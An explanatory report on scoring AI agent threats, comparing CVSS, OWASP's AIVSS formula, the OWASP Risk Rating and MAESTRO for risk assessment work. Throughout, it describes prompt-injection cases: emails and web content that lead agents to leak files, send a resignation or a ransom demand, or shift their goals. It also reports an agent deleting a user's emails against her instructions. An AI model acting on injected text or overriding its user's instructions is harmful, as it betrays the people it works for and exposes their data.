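# Severity and Likelihood Scoring for AI Agent Threats

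## What is scored: agent threats, severity, likelihood and risk

Severity and likelihood scoring is a way of ranking security threats. An analyst estimates how much harm each threat would cause and how often it is likely to succeed, and the organisation spends its time and money on the threats that score worst. Security teams have long used such scores to rank weaknesses in ordinary software, and they now want to do the same for AI agents. Several methods exist for scoring agent threats, but there are few records of real attacks on agents to check the scores against.

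An AI agent is a language model that plans, uses tools and takes actions with some independence from its user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, both note that the field has no standard definition. Both use a working description in which a system pursues goals through external tools. The actions matter most for scoring because an agent may already have acted on a bad answer, while a chatbot leaves that decision to a person.

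The example throughout is an email assistant that works inside an employee's account. It reads all incoming mail, including mail from strangers. It writes summaries on request and can send messages in the employee's name.

### How an attack reaches an agent

Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts where a model will read it, and that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST), explains that developers generally have to combine their own trusted instructions with outside data in a single input. The model receives both as text, with no clear separation between them, so an attacker can write instructions into what looks like ordinary data, such as an email, a file or a website.

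In the email assistant example, a stranger sends the employee a message containing hidden instructions to forward confidential documents to an outside address. The assistant reads these instructions when the employee later asks for a summary of unread mail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives almost the same case as a hypothetical, with tax documents. It also describes a demonstration against the company's own browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email while working on it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

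Malicious instructions can reach the assistant by routes other than email. If the assistant looks up a sender's company on the web, the page's text enters the same input, as does anything a calendar or search tool returns. OWASP describes attacks that put the instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but people do not see.

Attackers have begun to target AI assistants through phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. Each message contained a conventional lure for the human reader, a password-protected attachment, and concealed text that could make an AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Common hiding places included HTML comments, invisible text and zero-width characters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so its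 analysis shows that attempts occur but not how often.

The harm an attack can do depends on the agent's permissions. Injected text can make even an assistant that only writes summaries mislead its user into opening a dangerous attachment. If the assistant can send mail, the same text can make it leak documents or send phishing messages to colleagues from an address they trust. If it can make payments, the attacker can take money directly. OpenAI points out that a browser agent can do much of what its user can do, so a successful attack could have equally broad effects. In the mildest of CAISI's test tasks, the hijacked agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In the worst, it emailed out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand.

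### Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, or others, through an information system. For the email assistant, the threat is that outsiders will use incoming mail to steal documents. A vulnerability is a weakness that a source of threats could exploit. Here, one might be that this particular product sends messages without asking the employee to confirm. An incident is an event that has happened, such as the theft of a contract through the assistant.

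People often use "threat", "vulnerability" and "incident" loosely, which makes scores less reliable. A vulnerability score describes one weakness in one product, but the same threat may be possible through several other weaknesses. An incident count includes only the incidents that someone noticed and reported.

Some harmful events have no attacker. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, against her instructions. According to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she could not stop it remotely and had to intervene physically. Yue's explanation, in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that her inbox was too large and the volume of mail set off context compaction, in which an agent nearing the limit of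 its working input compresses that input so it can continue.

NIST's definition of a threat covers cases without an attacker, since its list of threat sources includes human error, equipment failure and accidents alongside hostile attacks. Lists of agent threats also include both kinds. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* illustrates one category with EchoLeak, an attack that used hidden prompts to extract data, and another with a failure of the coding agent Replit that involved no attacker.

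Attacks and errors need different likelihood estimates. For an attack, NIST advises analysts to consider the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets; for an error, they can use historical evidence and other data. Attackers also change their target, timing or method in response to a defence, which NIST calls "threat shifting". Last year's rate of successful attacks may therefore not hold this year even if the software and its use stay the same, whereas the rate of accidental deletions may.

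### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm a threat causes if it succeeds. Likelihood is how often an analyst expects the threat to succeed in a given period. In NIST's procedure, analysts first estimate the chance that someone will initiate the event, then the chance that the event will cause harm once begun, and finally combine the two. Analysts need to state the period, because an event that is likely over ten years may be unlikely over six months.

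Risk combines severity and likelihood. In numbers, it is the product of three terms:

risk per year = attempts per year × probability of success per attempt × loss per success

Suppose attackers send the email assistant 200 malicious messages a year, 1% of them succeed, and each successful attack costs the company $50,000. The company should then expect two successful attacks and a loss of $100,000 a year.

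The result is an average, and actual years will differ from it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, leaving about a 13% chance of no loss. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it. The average may then stay the same, but there will be more years with few or no losses and some much worse ones.

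Because the terms are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If a company knows its losses and the attack success rate precisely, but the number of attempts only to within a factor of ten, it knows its risk only to within a factor of ten. The same calculation works for agent mistakes that involve no attacker if the first term becomes the number of tasks the agent carries out and the second becomes the chance of a harmful mistake per task.

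Each term also needs its own evidence. Logs and records of real attacks help estimate the number of attempts. Attack tests help estimate the probability of success, but not how often outsiders will try, because the testers decide how many attempts to make. Investigations of individual cases help estimate the loss, as does a company's knowledge of what its mailboxes contain. When experts vote on which threats matter most, they may be judging any of the three terms, or a mix of them that nobody can separate afterwards.

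Calibration means adjusting scores or probabilities until they match observed outcomes. If an analyst assigns a 1% chance of success to each of many attempts, about one in a hundred should succeed. If five in a hundred do, the analyst should raise the estimate. Calibration requires known outcomes, including those of failed attempts, and few are available for deployed agents.

### What a CVSS score measures

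The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities and runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns and maintains it. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, starts from a CVSS score and adds an agent-specific increase.

The current version is the one in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). An analyst begins with the base metrics, which describe the vulnerability itself. Five of them concern how hard it is to exploit:

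- where the attacker can attack from, whether across a network or only with physical access
- whether the attacker must get around built-in defences
- whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target system
- what privileges the attacker needs beforehand
- whether another person has to do something for the attack to work

The remaining base metrics concern impact. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems harmed outside it. An injection against the email assistant would be rated as easy to exploit on most of the exploitability metrics, because the attacker works across the internet, needs no account with the company, and relies on the employee only for an ordinary request. It is harder to decide which system the impact belongs to. FIRST counts a component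 as part of the vulnerable system if only that system uses it. Employees usually open their mailboxes with other programs too, so by this rule the mailbox would probably be a subsequent system, though another analyst could classify it differently.

The answers produce a score, which falls into one of four bands: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) or critical (9.0 to 10.0).

The base score measures severity, not risk. FIRST warns against using it alone to assess risk, and *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The score assumes a reasonable worst case. It does not estimate how many attackers will try, and it takes little account of how often an attempt succeeds. The metric for built-in defences explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The metric for particular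 conditions can record that an attack may need to be launched several times, but it has only two values, so it cannot distinguish an injection that works half the time from one that works once in a thousand tries.

Users can refine a base score in two ways. The threat metric, exploit maturity, records whether attackers have targeted the vulnerability or have tools that make it easier to exploit ("attacked"), whether only a public demonstration exists ("proof-of-concept"), or whether neither is known ("unreported"). If no value is supplied, the calculation assumes "attacked". That default is pessimistic for most entries in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, written by the CVSS SIG, the FIRST group that develops the standard, reports that only three to five percent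 of them have known exploits. The environmental metrics adjust the score to a particular installation. In one of the guide's examples, putting a vulnerable device behind a firewall lowers its score from 9.3 to 8.7. NVD publishes only base scores, so the organisation that uses the software has to make both refinements itself. Even a value of "attacked" doesn't show how often attacks occur. EPSS, which forecasts exploitation, and the KEV catalogue, which lists known cases of it, address likelihood more directly.

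CVSS scores are ordinal, so they give an order, but their differences and products have no fixed meaning. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the developers derived the version 4.0 scores from a ranking. They sorted some 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets and repeatedly asked experts which of two sets was more severe. They then used Elo, the chess rating algorithm, to turn the answers into a ranking. Five members of the CVSS group marked where the boundaries between the severity bands should fall, and the developers averaged their choices and fitted the ranked sets into the scores available in each band.

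A vulnerability with a score of 8 ranks above one with a score of 4, but it isn't necessarily twice as harmful. Multiplying a score of 8 by 200 attempts and a 1% success rate gives 16, which has no unit and doesn't measure an amount of harm. If the score is replaced with a loss in dollars per successful attempt, the same calculation gives an expected loss in dollars.

### Why one flaw has no single score

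Agents often behave differently when they receive the same input in the same state, while ordinary software mostly does not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring this with outcome consistency, which is whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails when it repeats a task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), each agent repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions, and results varied on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. In a larger set of 87 tasks, one model passed 24 at least once but only 12 of them on every run. These tasks were not attacks, but attack results vary in the same way. When CAISI tried five kinds of hijacking once each, the average success rate was 57%; when it tried each 25 times, the rate rose to 80%. A report could give either figure as the success rate, and the right choice depends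 on how many tries a real attacker gets.

Severity varies with the deployment. Vendors may not know how customers use a product, as the CVSS SIG points out, so they score for the worst case across all customers. With agents, severity can vary greatly between customers. One company might let its email assistant write only to colleagues, and only after the employee approves each message. Another might let the same assistant write to anyone, unattended, from an account that holds its merger plans. The same flaw could cause a thousand times more loss per successful attack at the second company.

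The model behind a product can also change. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained the model behind its browser agent against newly discovered attacks and had already moved all users to the new version. An attack success rate from the month before applied to an agent those users no longer had. Testing a newer model only with existing attacks can also understate its vulnerability. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but attacks that testers developed specifically for the new model reached 81%.

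## The OWASP scoring formula for AI agents and what its numbers do

A CVSS base score describes a flaw but doesn't cover whether the flawed program can plan, remember earlier sessions or act without approval. An AIVSS assessor therefore rates the agent on ten factors, and the total determines how far the score rises above the flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) gives the release date of version 0.8 as 19 March 2026. No later version appears to have followed by early December.

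OWASP illustrates the idea with an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw might have a CVSS score of 8.0 (High). An agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without anyone stepping in. OWASP considers that outcome catastrophic and wants the flaw rated Critical.

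### The ten factors and the formula

The assessor rates each factor 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as cloud administration |
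| Language | Takes structured inputs only | Uses natural language for search and answers | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
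| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on roles freely while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

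The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which enters the formula as follows:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's score and the top of the scale. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift closes. For an agent with a factor sum of 10, the uplift would close nearly all of it.

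The threat multiplier depends on exploit maturity. It is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 when defences are weak or absent, 0.83 when they are partial, and 0.67 when they are strong, meaning the organisation has validated them and can enforce them consistently. An assessor without better information uses 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor. The result, rounded to one decimal place, falls into the same four bands as a CVSS score.

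### Two worked examples

In OWASP's goal manipulation example, an attacker uses a series of prompt injections to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant. The assistant starts giving inaccurate answers, and behaviour monitoring does not detect the change. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack takes skill and patience and the direct damage is small. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each score 1, autonomy scores 0.5, and the other three factors score 0, for a factor sum of 6.5.

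uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, or 7.1 (High)

In the tool misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent that is open to the internet and can use internal code generation tools, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, near the top of the scale, and the factor sum is 9.0.

uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

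AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.92, or 9.9 (Critical)

The assistant with no tools gains five points, while the agent that can run code inside a company gains half a point. The AIVSS uplift adds most to flaws with the lowest CVSS scores, because they are furthest below the maximum of 10. OWASP describes agent capabilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but a multiplier would add most to the highest scores. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, meaning it has no impact, would still score 6.3 for the goal manipulation agent.

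When a flaw has a small CVSS score and a large uplift, the project treats the deployment as the main source of risk and recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools and memory before patching the flaw. This is sensible for prompt injection, which developers often cannot patch in the usual sense. But a large uplift is weak evidence that the deployment is the main source of risk, since any minor flaw in a capable agent produces the same pattern.

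### What changed from version 0.5

In the earlier version 0.5, OWASP took the plain average of the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied it by the threat multiplier. The factor list was almost the same, with goal-driven planning in place of natural language. OWASP suggested a multiplier of 0.91 for a flaw with no known exploit.

Averaging could lower the score of a serious flaw. In the supply chain example, a state-backed attacker plants code in an open-source library and takes complete control of any machine that starts an agent built on it. The CVSS score is 9.3. Version 0.5 set the factor sum at only 1.0, on the grounds that the agent was merely the victim and its abilities added little to the initial compromise. The average brought the score down to 5.0, which is Medium. Version 0.8 prevents this because the uplift can only raise the CVSS score, and only the mitigation factor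 can lower it.

The new version also changed the ratings. The supply chain factor sum rose from 1.0 to 6.5, although the scenario and the CVSS score stayed the same. Non-determinism, for instance, rose from 0 to 1 because the conditions that activate a backdoor "may be probabilistic". Those conditions are a property of the attacker's code, but the rubric covers variation in the agent. The goal manipulation score rose from 3.0 to 7.1. With the old factor sum of 4.0, the new formula gives 5.2, so the formula accounts for a little over half of the increase and the new ratings account for the rest.

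OWASP described the factor sums in its version 0.5 examples as "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking", so those examples could not independently confirm the ranking. Version 0.8 presents a survey of contributors as an outside check but does not compare its scores with records of attacks or losses.

### Why most scores end near the top

The table lists OWASP's scored example for each of its ten core risks, sorted by CVSS score. The last two columns each change one input, with the first of them setting the threat multiplier to 0.50 and the second setting the mitigation factor to 0.67.

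| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | v0.5 score | v0.8 score | v0.8, no known exploit | v0.8, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
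| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The CVSS scores cover all four bands: three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. The version 0.8 scores cover only two, with seven Critical and three High. Under version 0.5 largely the same scenarios came out as four High, five Medium and one Low. (The orchestration example had a lower CVSS score then, 8.3.)

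Rearranging the formula shows why the scores bunch. Before mitigation, AIVSS is a weighted average of the CVSS score and the number 10:

AIVSS = (1 − w) × CVSS + w × 10, where w = (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

In the ten examples, w ranges from 0.63 to 0.92, so the constant 10 always has more weight than the flaw's CVSS score. For an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, two flaws whose CVSS scores differ by four points have AIVSS scores that differ by only 1.1. If the factor sum is 9.0, as in the tool misuse example, every flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated Critical.

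A security team that owns several capable agents would therefore find most of its list in the top band. Those scores may accurately reflect how dangerous the agents are, but they don't help the team decide what to fix first.

OWASP states that amplification can significantly reorder findings and tells practitioners to follow the AIVSS ranking over the CVSS one. In OWASP's own examples, however, AIVSS only separates the two findings that tie at 9.4 under CVSS and swaps the positions of cascading failures and identity impersonation.

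The formula can change the CVSS order of an agent's flaws only if the assessor rates each flaw separately, and the order then depends on ten extra judgements per flaw. If the ratings describe the whole agent, w is the same for every flaw in it and the order stays the same. The document is unclear about which approach to use, because it refers to assessing "the system" against the factors but also describes the uplift as specific to each vulnerability.

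### What evidence of attacks changes

The threat multiplier is the only part of the formula that reflects evidence about whether attackers exploit a flaw, and it applies only to the uplift. If attackers began exploiting the goal manipulation flaw, the multiplier would rise from 0.97 to 1.00 and the score from 7.08 to 7.24. The score for tool misuse would rise by less than 0.02.

Changing the rating to "no known exploit" lowers the score more for flaws with a low CVSS score. Goal manipulation drops from 7.1 to 4.7, while tool misuse drops only from 9.9 to 9.7 and stays Critical. If nobody had ever exploited or demonstrated any of the ten examples, four would still be Critical and four High.

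Exploit maturity does not change the CVSS part of the score, because AIVSS keeps the base score's default assumption that the flaw is under active attack, even when the flaw is only theoretical.

OWASP gives two reasons for treating a demonstrated attack as nearly equal to a real one. Exploits against agents are often written in plain language, so an attacker can reuse one without compiling code or matching a particular environment. Attackers can also use AI agents to turn a published description into a working exploit. Both reasons are plausible, but they only show that attacking is easy. How many attackers will try also depends on what they stand to gain. The project offers no figures on how many demonstrated agent attacks became real ones, so the value of 0.97 is a judgement.

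The formula has no term for how often an attempt succeeds, although the document says that agents require a shift from exploitability to probability. The nearest factor is non-determinism, which can give a higher score to an agent that is harder to attack. Suppose one assistant follows an injected instruction every time and another follows it only sometimes. The first is the easier target, but it gets 0 for non-determinism, while the second gets up to 1. With the other ratings from the goal manipulation example, the first scores 6.3 and the second scores 7.1.

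### Mitigation

The mitigation factor applies to the whole score, unlike the threat multiplier. "Strong" mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7. All ten examples then fall in the Medium band, from a minor loss of accuracy in a chat assistant to the takeover of an agent that controls all the others. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out a Critical rating.

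The assessor's choice among three descriptions of the defences can therefore affect the score more than everything else in the calculation. A team that describes its defences as strong can take any finding out of the top two bands, even when the flaw would give an attacker full control. To count as strong, defences must be validated and consistently enforced under real conditions. But a defence may meet this standard against known attacks and fail against new ones, as happened when CAISI's testers wrote attacks for a specific model.

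OWASP holds that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, so the lower limit of 0.67 prevents any defence from taking more than a third off the score. OWASP describes this value as a provisional anchor that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, a defence that stops half of all attacks can receive the same reduction as one that stops 99.9%, provided both meet the description.

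The document also doesn't make clear whether some defences should lower a factor's rating or count as mitigation. Suppose the prompt injection flaw in the email assistant has a CVSS score of 7.0, and the assistant has a factor sum of 4.5, which includes a full 1 for autonomy because it sends mail unattended. The AIVSS score is 8.3. The company then makes the employee approve every outgoing message. The score falls to 8.0 if the assessor lowers autonomy from 1 to 0, to 6.9 if the assessor records partial mitigation instead, and to 5.6 if the assessor considers the mitigation strong. An assessor could also count the change in both places, and the document doesn't forbid this. The same ambiguity affects tools and non-determinism, because the rubric lowers the tool rating for tight limits and the non-determinism rating for guardrails.

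### Small changes in the ratings

OWASP acknowledges some limits of its scores. It calls them ordinal, warns against averaging them, and tells assessors to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. It does consider a difference meaningful when it crosses a band boundary, such as the one between 6.8 and 7.2. OWASP is also working on a companion method based on SSVC decision trees.

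Reading scores by severity band removes false precision within a band but makes the boundaries more important. When the threat multiplier is 0.97, raising any one factor by 0.5 adds (10 − CVSS) × 0.0485 to the score. In the memory manipulation example, a disgruntled employee plants false material in a database that a public relations agent relies on. The agent's tools factor is rated 0.5, but an assessor who considered its ability to publish text more serious could rate it 1. That would add 0.2 points, raising the score from 8.9 to 9.1 and making the finding Critical.

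Goal manipulation is equally close to a severity boundary, but just above it. Its score is 7.1, and lowering the self-modification factor from 1 to 0.5 would reduce it to 6.7, which is Medium. A strict reading of the rubric would give the lower rating. The rubric reserves 1 for agents that can alter tools or control flow, or write and run code, and gives 0.5 to those that can change only their prompts or configuration. The example assigns 1 because the attacker's conditioning leads the agent to update its own goal. The factor's general definition does mention changing goals, so the higher rating is also defensible, and two careful assessors could place the same flaw in different bands.

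The arithmetic is also hard to reconcile with the warning about ordinal scores. The formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10, multiplies the remainder, and adds the product back to the score. These steps assume that equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in severity. Summing the factors similarly assumes that a half-step in persistence matters as much as a half-step in autonomy. Both assumptions still affect the result when the final number is read only as a severity band.

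### Whether CVSS has already counted some factors

An uplift is justified only if the factors describe something the CVSS score leaves out, but several repeat what it already covers. OWASP tells assessors to rate the impact on "subsequent" systems, those outside the vulnerable one, by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated authority and links to other agents. Assessors then score those routes again under the factors for tools, identity and multi-agent interaction.

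In the tool misuse example, the CVSS rating for subsequent systems is high because the agent connects to internal development tools. The agent also gets 1 for its access to those tools and 1 for its links to agents in the development pipeline. In the supply chain example, the CVSS score assumes no user interaction because the malicious code runs automatically when the agent starts. The autonomy factor gets 1 for the same reason, since the code runs without human review.

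Removing the overlap changes little for flaws that are already near 10. Setting both the tools and multi-agent factors to 0 lowers the tool misuse score from 9.9 to 9.8. Removing the overlap matters more in the middle of the scale. In the critical systems example, malware on a technician's laptop feeds false readings to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. The CVSS score already includes the shutdown as a high loss of availability. The agent also gets 1 for tools because it controls the pumps and chemical dosing. Without that factor, the score is 8.9 instead of 9.2, and the finding drops from Critical to High.

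Some of the factors cover risks that have no direct entry in the CVSS base metrics. A planted memory can affect every later session, and an agent that nobody can trace may do damage for longer before anyone notices. The SQL injection example is less convincing, because a CVSS assessor who follows the instructions on subsequent systems would already give the emailing agent a higher impact rating than the passive tool.

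Other researchers agree that CVSS alone is too narrow for agents. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) studies skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. It argues that CVSS version 4.0 considers only software's fixed characteristics and therefore misses how easily instructions can hijack a skill and how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with others. For example, a skill that reads private files is a greater threat when another can send data out. This argument supports adjusting CVSS for agents, but not the particular adjustment in AIVSS, which has no factor for how easily an attacker can hijack the agent.

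### A trial on payment agents

The most detailed independent use of AIVSS concerns the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google design that lets shopping agents authorise and make payments for their users. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to the protocol and scores each one separately for five ways to deploy it. The paper came out in August 2026 but uses AIVSS version 0.5. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one deployment.

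Their scores depend heavily on which version of the formula is used. Context poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that shapes a purchase before the user signs for it, scored 7.2, with a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. Replay of a payment authorisation, with a CVSS score of 8.9, scored 6.3 when a single agent reused the authorisation and 6.7 when several agents could use it at once. With the same inputs, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.4 for context poisoning, and 9.3 and 9.4 for the two forms of replay, which moves replay from Medium to Critical. The two versions' factor lists differ by one item, but this does not affect replay's band, because at a CVSS score of 8.9 a single factor rated 0.5 is enough to make a threat Critical under version 0.8.

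Aviv and colleagues also wrote stricter rules for two of the factors. They counted non-determinism only where a language model's decision contributes to the attack's success, and self-modification only where the agent can alter its own code, prompt, configuration or policy while running. Under these rules, the memory manipulation agent would probably lose its full mark for self-modification and score 8.4, because it only retrieves text that an insider planted.

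To see whether other people would reach the same results, the researchers recruited eight raters from universities and industry. After two practice examples, each rater assessed 15 threats, including five that all eight assessed. The raters filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the scores. The result fell in the same band as the original score in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

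Agreement between raters was 0.984 (95% confidence interval 0.963 to 1.000) on Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to one category being much more common than others. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.802, with a much wider interval of 0.520 to 0.978. Both statistics were calculated with partial credit for near misses, so ratings one band apart lowered them only a little. The raters also had the stricter factor rules and a fixed deployment, which assessors in ordinary companies may lack.

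Raters also agree on bands more easily when the bands are wide and the formula shrinks the differences between their ratings. Under version 0.5, a half-step disagreement on one factor moves the score by about 0.24 for any flaw. Under version 0.8, it moves the score by less than that for any flaw with a CVSS score above 5, and many of those flaws are Critical anyway. Raters could therefore agree almost perfectly on the band while disagreeing about the agent's factors.

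The study did not test whether higher scores go with greater harm or more frequent attacks. No complete public deployment of the protocol existed, so Aviv and colleagues built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight High threats. The attacks show that these threats are feasible under the test conditions. Aviv and colleagues presented no comparable demonstrations for the 40 lower-scoring threats, some of which might have been just as feasible.

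## Likelihood-times-impact tables, attack trees and other scores

AIVSS has no term for how often an attack succeeds, but several other methods include likelihood as a separate factor. Most of them use ratings on a short scale instead of counted attempts and measured success rates, so a team can use them without attack records.

### The OWASP Risk Rating

OWASP designed its Risk Rating for ordinary applications. It starts from the standard model, in which risk is likelihood multiplied by impact. The analyst rates twelve factors from 0 to 9. Eight of them concern likelihood:

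- the attackers' skill, their motive, the access or resources they need, and the size of the group
- how easy the weakness is to find and to exploit, how widely people know about it, and how likely an attack is to go undetected

The other four concern impact: loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. Accountability here means being able to trace the attack to a person. The analyst averages the eight likelihood ratings and the four impact ratings separately. An average below 3 is Low, 3 to below 6 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. A table then combines the two labels. High likelihood with High impact gives Critical, High with Medium gives High, and two Mediums give Medium.

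*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models, rated 52 threats with both this method and CVSS version 3.1. The entry closest to the email assistant is user data exfiltration. Its likelihood ratings average 6.5, because many people could attempt the attack and the technique is public, although Moia and colleagues considered the weakness fairly hard to find and exploit. Its impact ratings are 6 for confidentiality, 0 for both integrity and availability, and 9 for accountability, an average of 3.75. These averages count as High likelihood and Medium impact, which together give the threat an overall rating of High. Under CVSS the same threat scored 3.1, which is Low.

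Part of the gap comes from accountability, which CVSS does not cover. Without the accountability rating of 9, the impact average would fall to 2 and the label to Medium.

Averaging also limits how severe a data theft can be rated. If an attacker used the email assistant to steal every document in the mailbox and left no trace, the ratings would be 9, 0, 0 and 9. The average of 4.5 is only Medium, so the theft could never be rated Critical. OWASP lets analysts rate business impact instead, such as financial damage, which avoids this problem if the company knows what its documents are worth. Moia and colleagues left out business impact because it varies between companies.

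The two methods gave the same label to 29 of the 52 threats. The OWASP label was higher for 17 and lower for 6. Six threats were Critical under OWASP and none under CVSS. One of the six was agent infection, which includes AI worms and matters for an assistant that can both read and send mail. Each method gave identical scores to six techniques for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, so neither method could rank those techniques against each other.

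For each threat, Moia and colleagues wrote a scenario in which the target met all the attack's prerequisites and had a vulnerability that the attacker could use. The likelihood ratings therefore describe how likely an attack is against a system already open to it, and leave out the chance that a particular company runs such a system. Moia and colleagues present the scores as reference points that reflect their own interpretation, and another analyst could reasonably choose different scenarios.

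Analysts can also read the factors differently. On OWASP's archived wiki, editors argued over whether "skill level" means the skill an attack requires or, as one of them insisted, the skill of the people likely to try it. Under either reading, a higher skill rating raises the likelihood average, so a harder attack can score as more likely. Moia and colleagues rated skill at 9 for an attack that flips bits in the hardware running the model, and at 6 for simple manipulation of the model's instructions. That three-point difference raises the average by 0.375, enough to move a likelihood of 5.75 from Medium to High.

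### The MAESTRO scoring guide

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents and people it deals with. MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology* replaces the twelve factors with two choices, one of four severity levels and one of four likelihood levels. This table gives the resulting risk level:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Critical severity |
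|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| Likely | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| Very likely | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

High is the natural severity rating for the email assistant because it covers exposure of confidential data. The likelihood is harder to choose because prompt injection by email could fit two ratings. "Possible" covers a known attack that takes moderate skill and some preparation, while "Likely" covers a straightforward attack with readily available tools or techniques. If the analyst chooses "Likely", the risk is Critical and the company should block the assistant until it has dealt with the problem. With "Possible", the risk is High and the company has one or two development cycles to fix it.

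The likelihood levels combine the attacker's skill, the number of controls that must fail, and whether exploits are known. No level is tied to a frequency or a period, so "Likely" could mean one successful attack a year or fifty, and nobody can later check the rating against a count of incidents.

When two threats have the same risk level, the one that attackers can reach from further away comes first, and then the one that depends less on special conditions. The guide also adjusts for defences:

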